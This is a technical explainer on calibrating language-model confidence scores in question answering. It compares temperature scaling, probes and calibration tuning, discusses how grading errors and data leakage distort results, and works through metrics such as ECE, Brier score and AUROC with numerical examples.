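# Temperature scaling and probes as baselines for calibrating language models on question answering

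## Confidence, correctness and calibration in question answering

Language models answer questions fluently, and their wrong answers usually read much like their right ones. Researchers therefore attach a confidence to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. These numbers are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Raw scores from language models are often poorly calibrated, and there are several ways to correct them. Temperature scaling and probes are simple methods that take little compute, and they serve as baselines for judging methods that take more, such as retraining the model.

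Confidence applies to a single answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes it from uncertainty, which describes how widely a model's predictions spread over all possible answers to a question.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each layer of its network, the model holds a vector of numbers for every token position in the text so far. These vectors are its hidden states. A last step converts the final layer's hidden state at the latest position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These unnormalised scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

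$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $K$ is the number of tokens. The software running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random, adds it to the text and repeats.

A model might be asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with four options: (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne, (D) Perth. If the logits of the four letters are 3, 4, 1 and 0 (invented numbers), a softmax over them gives A 26%, B 70%, C 3% and D 1%. Each answer is a single token, so the token's probability is the probability of the whole answer.

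Without the options, the same model has many ways to give the same answer. Its probabilities might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Free-text answer | Probability of the exact string |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.26 |
| Canberra | 0.24 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.24 |
| It's Canberra | 0.22 |
| Anything else | 0.04 |

The model still favours Canberra by 70 to 26. But the most probable string is now "Sydney", because Canberra's share is split three ways.

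### The probability of a token, a string and a correct answer

People use the word "confidence" for three different quantities, and the free-text case pulls them apart.

A token's probability depends on all the text before it. Once a model has written "Syd", the token "ney" is nearly certain, but only as a matter of spelling. Similarly, when a model reasons before it answers, the tokens of its final answer can be highly probable given a faulty chain of reasoning, as Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) point out in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 35% of the problems in GSMHard, a set of difficult arithmetic word problems. The average probability of its answer tokens differed from its accuracy by 0.62, where 0 is perfect, so the model must have given its answer tokens probabilities close to 1 almost every time.

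The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer of $n$ tokens. Length alone drags this number down: ten tokens at 0.9 each give a string probability of 0.35. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes most of that effect and returns 0.9. It does nothing about paraphrase. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare the problem to a multiple-choice test with a synonym of one option added as a further option. A sensible model would divide its probability between the two, and each would look less likely than the idea they share.

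Findings are mixed on how well string probability predicts correctness. Kapoor and colleagues used MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with and without its answer options. With the options, the probability of the chosen letter predicted correctness well, and did so better as models improved. Without them, a length-adjusted string probability generally failed to predict which answers were right. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) often found that more probable answers were more often correct across the questions of a single dataset, most strongly on mathematics problems. Among several answers to the same question, the relationship was weak or inconsistent. A high string probability may therefore help to identify the questions a model can handle, at least in some subjects, but it is a poor way to choose between competing answers to one question, such as "Sydney" and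 "Canberra".

Someone deciding whether to act on an answer wants to know the probability that it is correct, not how predictable its wording was. Any one answer is either right or wrong, so the probability describes how often answers with the same score are correct. In a preliminary study, Kapoor and colleagues showed participants a model's answers with a confidence score for each. Participants relied on the scores when they came from a calibrated method and mostly ignored them when they were random.

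In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that token probabilities should not be used as estimates of probabilities about the world. For a coin biased towards heads, a model trained to imitate text will give probabilities that reflect what people tend to write about coins. A model rewarded for the best single guess should answer "heads" with a probability of 1. Neither probability is the coin's true chance of landing heads. They recommend having the model state a probability explicitly, unless someone trains a separate estimator for the purpose.

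The argument is sound as a warning, but it proves less about multiple choice than it might seem to. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models' letter probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Even for free text, the probabilities can carry the right information once the strings are grouped by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, merged those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. In the Australian example that share is 0.70. This measure, often called semantic confidence, was well calibrated for base models, which have had only their initial training on text. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did step-by-step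 reasoning, and most people use models with one or both.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a question, estimated before it starts, from the chance that the answer it has just produced is right. If the model gets a question right half the time, the estimate beforehand should be 0.5. After the model has answered, a good score should be higher for the right attempts than for the wrong ones.

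### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination, which calibration does not measure, is how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scores' absolute size. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination, meaning that it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 to every answer. The score matches the model's average accuracy but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

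Confidence scores can also be badly calibrated but still useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and gave a probability for each. After exclusions, 87 problems remained. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved 9, a rate of 0.103. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The scores still had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or above, against 5 of the other 70. The exact AUROC deserves little weight, because there were only nine successes and the model had chosen the problems itself.

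A simple rescaling can correct overconfidence of this kind, but not poor discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a rescaling that preserves the order does not change it. Weak discrimination also makes it hard to filter out errors without losing correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

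### Raw scores from the model's own judgement

For free-text answers, two common sources of a score put the question of correctness to the model itself.

P(True) is the probability a model puts on "true" when asked whether a given answer is correct. In the version of Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt repeats the question, shows a proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is

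$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the probabilities of the two option tokens. This turns an open-ended answer back into a choice between single tokens, so its length and phrasing no longer enter the arithmetic. The judgement behind the number can still be poor. Without worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) badly calibrated, with typical values near 50%. Adding examples helped, though mainly with calibration and much less with ranking. The extra question also costs computation, but Ma and colleagues cut the additional token processing by 88% by appending it to the original response instead of starting a fresh prompt.

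Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes out as text, such as "90%". It requires no access to probabilities, so it is the easiest confidence score to get from a commercial model, but it tends to be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and the models were often underconfident on easy ones. Newer systems vary. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test.

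Both scores can be adjusted by rescaling. P(True) depends only on the difference between the "true" and "false" logits, and dividing that difference by a constant makes the score more or less extreme. A stated percentage $p$ can be rescaled by dividing its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, in the same way, after capping any answer of exactly 100% at a slightly lower value. A constant of about 2.6 lowers 98% to 82%, which would correct GPT-5.6-sol's average. But nearly all of its answers fell in the 90–100% band, so the corrected scores would be close together around 82%, much like the constant score of 0.6 used by Yona and colleagues.

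### Three corrections and what they need

Temperature scaling needs only the output probabilities and some graded answers. It divides the logits by one positive number $T$, chosen to fit the grades. With $T = 2$, the 70% for Canberra in the four-option example falls to 51%, and Canberra remains the first choice. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the "temperature" setting users adjust by hand to vary a model's text uses the same calculation, but without fitting $T$ to graded answers.

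A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a language model's hidden state as input and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. The model stays frozen while the probe is trained. Because a probe needs hidden states, it in practice requires a model with open weights. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states from before the first token of the answer, and these probes predicted success better than the models' verbalized confidence did.

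Calibration tuning fine-tunes a language model on graded answers so that it predicts whether an answer is correct. This is usually done with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, although their full training set had about 20,000 and each run took one to three GPU-days.

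### What a baseline is for

If a tuned model has a much lower calibration error than the raw scores it started from, the tuning may have made its scores better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. It may also only have made every score less extreme, which fitting a single number, the temperature, could have done in seconds. Comparing the tuned model with the raw scores can't distinguish these explanations, so the comparison should use raw scores rescaled by a temperature fitted on the same graded answers.

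*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares a model's raw true-or-false scores with the same scores after a two-parameter correction, fitted on a calibration set of 500 graded answers, and with the scores of a separate LoRA scorer trained on 8,000. The LoRA scorer gets its own correction, fitted on the same calibration set, so that neither method does better merely because its scores are better scaled.

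A probe is a harder baseline to beat than temperature scaling because it can improve the ranking of answers as well as the scale of the confidence scores. It shows how much information about correctness the frozen hidden states already hold. If tuning beats a probe trained on the same labels, changing the model's internal features probably helped; otherwise, the retraining was unnecessary. The labels must be the same because grading answers is a large part of the work, and a method trained on 20,000 graded answers should beat one trained on 500.

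An even simpler baseline is to report the model's average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Finlay and colleagues warn that this can look well calibrated. A new method with an excellent calibration error but an AUROC near 0.5 has done no better than this baseline.

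## Grading the answers and measuring the confidence scores

Temperature scaling, probes and calibration tuning all learn from answers that carry a grade, right or wrong. An experiment that compares them has five steps:

1. Generate answers. The model answers each question either once, taking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), or several times with random sampling.
2. Grade each answer against a reference answer, as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
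3. Split the questions into a training set, a temperature-fitting set and a test set.
4. Train the probe or the tuned model on the training set, fit the temperature on the set reserved for it, and score the answers in the test set.
5. Measure the calibration and discrimination of the test scores.

Grading and splitting need the most care. A mistake in either one shifts all the later figures, often without leaving any visible sign.

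### Grading free-text answers

A multiple-choice answer is easy to grade, because a program only has to compare two letters. For free text, the simplest method is substring matching, which passes an answer if it contains the reference answer. This method wrongly rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and wrongly accepts an answer that names several candidates if one of them is correct.

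Most researchers now use another language model to grade the answers, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The grader is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replies yes or no. Kapoor and colleagues instructed the grader to ignore small differences in formatting but to fail any response that gives two different answers. The grader does not need to know the subject. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), for instance, the prompt only asks it to compare the answer with the reference.

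Kapoor and colleagues also checked automatic grading against human grading. LLaMA-2 13B Chat answered questions from five MMLU subjects with the options removed, and some of the authors graded its answers by hand. For each subject, they then compared the model's accuracy under human grading with its accuracy under each automatic method.

| Grading method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Range across the five subjects |
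|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 16.8 points | 12.4 to 22.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.7 points | 2.3 to 14.8 |
| GPT-4 | 4.5 points | 1.0 to 14.5 |

The graders' errors varied a lot by subject. GPT-4 was the best grader overall, but in philosophy it was off by 14.5 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-3.5. The comparison also measures only total accuracy, so a grader that wrongly passed ten answers and wrongly failed ten others would have an error of zero. These graders are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they still matter for interpreting the calibration-tuning results of Kapoor and colleagues, who chose GPT-3.5 for its speed and cost.

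Recent papers often use open-weight graders and report far fewer errors. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used Qwen3-32B to grade short answers to factual questions. In an audit of 200 answers, they found one wrong grade, because the grader had treated two South African stadiums as the same place. They read only 44 of the 200 by hand, mostly those where string matching disagreed with the grader, so they could have missed errors among the rest. In a check of 500 answers, they reviewed the 214 that did not exactly match a reference string and confirmed 210 of the grades. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports one mismatch between grader and human, over a long paraphrase, in 100 outputs inspected by hand.

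These low error rates all come from questions with short answers that leave little to dispute. They are weak evidence of how accurately essays or code can be graded, and a partly right answer has no correct yes-or-no grade.

### How grading errors distort the results

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by two rates. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the grader will on average report

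$$a = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose that a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and that the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. The grader will pass 86.5% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 35.5% of those with a confidence of 0.3, so the high scores will look overconfident and the low scores underconfident. A temperature fitted to these grades would make the scores less extreme to match the grader's mistakes. These mistakes also pull AUROC towards 0.5.

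That calculation assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence scores. If they are related, they can make a method look better than it is. For example, a grader might accept plausible but wrong answers about obscure people, and a probe might give those answers high scores. The shared mistake would then count as good calibration. Xi and colleagues say that their audit does not rule out such a correlation. One precaution is to use different graders for training and testing, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* does with Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. A probe then gains nothing on the test from learning errors that only the training grader makes, though it can still gain from errors that both graders make.

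With a sample of answers graded by both people and the model, a researcher can estimate the two rates and solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

When the grader is poor, the correction's denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the result. The rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse their ranking, and gives a real example on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The same problem can affect a single model's calibration curve, because the grader may be less reliable on the hard questions that fill the low-confidence bins. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the grader's output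 as the truth or apply rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

The effect of grading errors depends on how common they are. When Xi and colleagues corrected the two grades they judged wrong out of 500, the calibration error stayed at 0.036 for their probe and 0.19 for the model's stated confidence. Errors this rare cannot explain the gap between the two. But when a grader misjudges accuracy by 8.7 points, a calibration error of a few points means very little.

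### What leaks when one set serves two purposes

A probe can memorise its training answers. A hidden state in Qwen3-14B, one of the models that Xi and colleagues studied, contains 5,120 numbers. With that many inputs, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 training answers perfectly, even if the grades are random. If a researcher then fits the temperature on the same answers, the fit keeps improving as $T$ shrinks towards zero and the scores move towards 0 and 1, because every right answer already scores above 0.5 and every wrong one below it. The probe will then make mistakes on new questions with near-total confidence. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Kapoor and colleagues avoided it by reserving 2,000 graded answers for fitting the temperature.

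Fitting the temperature on the test set distorts the results less, because a single parameter can't overfit much. It still gives the method information that nobody would have in practice, such as the model's accuracy on those questions.

Using the test set to choose between many versions of a probe is a more serious leak. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues searched 1,760 combinations of layer, activation type and regularisation strength. The best of 1,760 test results would be partly due to luck, so they chose the probe using separate validation questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They then tested it on TriviaQA and on three other benchmarks intended as unfamiliar data. In an earlier version of the work, validation questions from two of those benchmarks had also influenced the choice, so those two were not fully independent tests. Removing those questions did not change the choice for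 Qwen3-14B, but moved the probe for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, by one layer.

When the model answers each question several times, all the answers to a question should go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe can do well on the test by remembering which questions were hard. On MMLU, Xi and colleagues divided the training questions into two halves and scored each half with a probe trained on the other. They also removed duplicates. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) split questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, by date, training on 1983 to 2023 and testing on 2024 to 2026.

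Semantic confidence can be inflated even without any training, because the same samples usually both determine the most common answer and supply its share. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, prove that this share is too high on average. For example, if a model gives two answers equally often, each has a true probability of 0.5, but in ten samples one will usually lead by chance, and the leader's share averages 0.62. Wang and colleagues therefore pick the answer on one batch of samples and measure its share on another. This removes the inflation but can slightly underestimate the top answer's probability, because the first batch sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most probable one. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows.

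### Five metrics and one set of 100 answers

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $y_i$ be its grade (1 or 0), and let $N$ be the number of answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

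$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Adaptive calibration error works like expected calibration error, except that each bin holds the same number of answers. This helps when most scores fall in a narrow range, because equal-width bins would group nearly all of them together. It helps less with stated confidences, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers and no choice of bins can separate identical scores.

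The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins, because they compare each confidence directly with the grade:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL. Each has its lowest expected value when the confidence equals the true probability, so overstating confidence does not improve the expected score. NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer adds at most 1 to the Brier sum, but it adds 4.6 to the NLL sum at a confidence of 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinity at 1.

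For AUROC, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, a tie counts as half.

Consider 100 answers. The method gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those are right. Accuracy is 75% in the upper group and 50% in the lower one, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$$

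$$\text{Brier} = \frac{45(0.1)^2 + 15(0.9)^2 + 20(0.4)^2 + 20(0.6)^2}{100} = 0.230$$

For AUROC, the 65 right and 35 wrong answers form 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 45 × 20 = 900 of them, and the scores are tied in 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63.

The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same 100 answers. One gives every answer a score of 0.65, the model's overall accuracy. The other keeps the two groups but replaces each group's score with that group's accuracy.

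| Scores | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.678 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.615 | 0.63 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE, so a paper that reported only ECE would rank it above the original scores. The constant also does better on the Brier score and NLL, by a smaller margin. Only AUROC shows that the original scores contain information that the constant lacks. If the scores for the two groups were corrected to 0.75 and 0.5, they would do at least as well as the constant on every metric. A single temperature can bring the original scores closer to these values but cannot match both.

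Splitting the Brier score into parts explains why the constant does so well. When all the answers in a bin have the same score, the Brier score equals

$$\text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the error rate, and it is the same for every method scored on the same answers. For the original scores, reliability is 0.0175, resolution is 0.015 and uncertainty is 0.2275. The error from overconfidence is slightly larger than the gain from separating the groups. The constant has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty.

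The same thing happens with real data. Qwen3-14B answered 6.6% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The probe that Xi and colleagues had trained on TriviaQA could rank the model's answers there, with an AUROC of 0.70, but its Brier score was 0.076. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.066, the model's average accuracy, would have produced a better Brier score of about 0.062.

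ECE also depends on the number of answers. In a bin of 50 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces a typical gap of four or five points. These chance gaps don't cancel out, because ECE ignores their sign. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on 10,000 answers. On random subsets of 500 answers, the same probe's ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. AUROC and the Brier score changed less. An ECE of 0.03 on a small test set may therefore be indistinguishable from perfect calibration. Comparisons of ECE between papers mean little if the sample sizes or bins differ.

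Repeated answers to one question carry less information than the same number of answers to different questions, so treating the ten answers to each question as independent would make the error bars too narrow. To get error bars, Xi and colleagues instead drew random samples of whole questions with replacement, 5,000 times, and recalculated the metrics each time.

Some answers have no score, usually because the model failed to state its confidence in a readable form. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Qwen3-14B gave a usable number for only 72% of its answers, while the probe scored all of them. Leaving out the unscored answers means testing the methods on different answers. Kapoor and colleagues instead filled in 0.5 for missing scores, but filling in a number can distort the results. When Xi and colleagues filled in 0, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from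 0.436 to 0.410, so the model's failure to follow instructions improved its result. Xi and colleagues preferred to compare methods on questions where every method had produced enough scores.

### Ranking answers to the same question

An ordinary AUROC pools answers to all the questions, so a method can score high by recognising easy questions, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

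Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A method gives a score of 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. Its AUROC, pooled over all twenty answers, is 0.90. But within each question all ten answers have the same score, so the scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

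Within-question AUROC measures this ability by comparing right and wrong answers only when they answer the same question. In this example it is 0.5. It requires questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Only 266 of Xi and colleagues' 1,000 TriviaQA questions met this requirement for Qwen3-14B. Their probe did much worse on this metric than on ordinary AUROC.

The pooled figure is enough for deciding which questions to pass to a human expert, but picking the best of ten sampled answers to the same question needs the within-question figure.

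### One response or the model's expected accuracy

The same distinction affects what the confidence score should predict. Finlay and colleagues distinguish two targets, which Yang and colleagues call response calibration and capability calibration. In response calibration, the target is the correctness of one particular answer. In capability calibration, it is the model's expected accuracy on the question, meaning the share of answers that would be right if the model answered it many times. The two targets coincide under greedy decoding because the model gives the same answer every time.

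Let $C$ be the correctness of a sampled answer (1 or 0), $\mu$ the expected accuracy on the question, and $s$ a confidence that depends only on the question. Since $C$ is 0 or 1, $C^2 = C$, and the expected Brier loss for a single response is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr] = s^2 - 2s\mu + \mu$$

The Brier loss against expected accuracy is $(s-\mu)^2 = s^2 - 2s\mu + \mu^2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $\mu - \mu^2$, which is the variance of $C$. Therefore

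$$(s-\mu)^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr] - \mu(1-\mu)$$

Yang and colleagues prove this identity for the average over a dataset. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.6 has a capability loss of 0 and an expected response loss of 0.24. A confidence of 0.9 has losses of 0.09 and 0.33. The difference is 0.24 in both cases because it depends only on the model's randomness. So, given enough data, methods that score only the question will rank in the same order under either loss.

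The choice of target matters for methods that also use the answer. A perfect checker would give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, so its response loss would be 0. But as estimates of the 60% expected accuracy, its scores would have an average squared error of 0.24.

Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, using Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Predictions based on the true correctness of a single response had a mean squared error of 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64 attempts. A probe trained to predict expected accuracy had errors of 0.047 and 0.013. Assigning a confidence of 0 after one wrong response implies that the next 63 will also be wrong, though one wrong response is only weak evidence of that.

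Response calibration is the right test for someone who has an answer and must decide whether to trust it. Capability calibration suits decisions made before there is an answer, such as which model to use or how many attempts to make.

To measure expected accuracy, Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, which took up to 24 hours on one GPU for each dataset. Even with 100 samples, the estimate $\hat\mu$ has a standard error of up to 0.05. This noise inflates the measured Brier loss, and subtracting $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/99$ for each question corrects for it on average. The correction is the same for every method, so it doesn't change how the methods rank.

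Some papers label a question as right if most of its sampled answers are right. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* describes a version with 20 samples, alongside the more usual method of grading one greedy answer. The majority label is less noisy than a single sampled response, but it discards how often the model is right, which capability calibration needs. A question the model gets right 11 times out of 20 receives the same label as one it gets right every time.

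## Fitting a temperature to a choice or a yes/no judgement

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

$T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. A larger $T$ makes them more equal, and as $T$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the $K$ options approaches $1/K$. A $T$ below 1 makes them less equal, and as $T$ approaches 0, the top option gets nearly all the probability. Overconfident scores therefore need a $T$ above 1.

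Some commercial models return log-probabilities instead of logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling gives the same result with either, because the two differ only by a constant for each question, which the softmax cancels. Scaling by $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalises, so $T = 2$ takes square roots before renormalising.

### Finding the best temperature

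The fit needs graded answers that played no part in training the model or the probe. It picks the $T$ with the lowest negative log-likelihood on those $n$ answers:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(T)$$

For multiple choice, $y_i$ is the correct option of question $i$. For a judgement about an answer, $y_i$ is "yes" if the answer was right and "no" if it was wrong. The language model runs once over the questions, and the search for the temperature then uses the saved logits and takes seconds.

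Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in $1/T$, so the search for the best $T$ can't get stuck in a false minimum. Almost any optimiser will work, including simple bisection, and scikit-learn has temperature scaling built in. At the best $T$, the average loss on the graded answers equals the average loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident model's actual loss is higher than this expected loss, and raising $T$ brings the two together.

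$T$ has no best value if the top option is correct on every question in the fitting set, because the fit then drives $T$ towards zero, as it does with a probe's memorised training answers. This can easily happen with a strong model and a small set. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 50 questions all right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding values of $T$ below 1 or slightly smoothing the labels. Forbidding values below 1 also prevents the fit from correcting an underconfident model.

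The opposite failure occurs when the logits of the correct options are, on average, no higher than those of the other options. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ grows, and every option ends up with the same probability.

### What to divide by the temperature

| Confidence score | Quantity divided by $T$ | Limit as $T$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | The logits of the option letters | $1/K$ (0.25 with four options) |
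| P(True) | The "true" logit minus the "false" logit | 0.5 |
| Probe | The probe's output before it becomes a probability | 0.5 |
| Verbalized confidence $s$ | The log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$ | 0.5 |

When the model answers with an option letter, the softmax should cover only the option letters. If it covers the whole vocabulary, a high temperature shifts probability to thousands of irrelevant tokens.

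The last three rows share one formula. Each score has log-odds $\ell$, and the rescaled confidence is

$$\sigma(\ell/T), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Verbalized probabilities need to be converted to estimated logits, by taking logarithms, before they go into the softmax. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the mistake of skipping this step "re-softmaxing", since the stated numbers are already probabilities. Without the conversion, a stated 0.9, paired with 0.1 for being wrong, becomes 0.69 at $T = 1$, where it should stay at 0.9, and a stated 1.0 becomes 0.73. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, apply the conversion to a single stated confidence by treating $s$ and $1-s$ as the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", which gives the formula above.

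The correction can be extreme. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correct answers but none for calibrated confidence. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model was right a little under 60% of the time and far too confident. The fitted temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1.0 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62.

The size of that temperature depends not only on the model but also on the cap placed on a stated confidence of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite. For $T = 47.9$ to turn 1.0 into 0.62, the cap must be about one ten-billionth below 1. With a cap of 0.99, a temperature of about 9.4 would give the same result. Other scores change too, with a stated 0.95 becoming 0.52 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. Anyone who reports a temperature for verbalized confidence should therefore also report the cap.

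### The 100 answers at a temperature of 2

In the earlier example, 60 answers had a confidence of 0.9 and 45 were right, while 40 had a confidence of 0.6 and 20 were right. The log-odds of 0.9 are $\ln 9$. Halving them gives $\ln 3$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75, the accuracy of that group. The same calculation changes 0.6 to 0.55, which is still above the second group's accuracy of 0.50.

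| Scores | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.678 | 0.63 |
| $T = 2$: 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.214 | 0.617 | 0.63 |
| Each group's accuracy: 0.75 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.615 | 0.63 |

One number removes most of the calibration error, and AUROC does not move. The value with the lowest NLL is actually about 2.06. It gives 0.744 and 0.549, and its ECE is slightly worse than at $T = 2$, 0.023 instead of 0.020. The reason is that the fit weights each answer's error by its log-odds:

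$$\sum_i \ell_i\,(y_i - p_i) = 0$$

Here $y_i$ is the grade and $p_i$ is the rescaled confidence. An answer with a raw score of 0.9 counts more than five times as much as one with a raw score of 0.6. The fit therefore allows an error of five points in the 0.6 group to keep the error in the 0.9 group within one point.

Another option is to choose the $T$ that makes average confidence equal to accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro report that this performs about as well as minimising NLL. In this example it gives $T \approx 2.3$. The ECE is still 0.035, because underconfidence in the upper group cancels overconfidence in the lower one when confidence is averaged.

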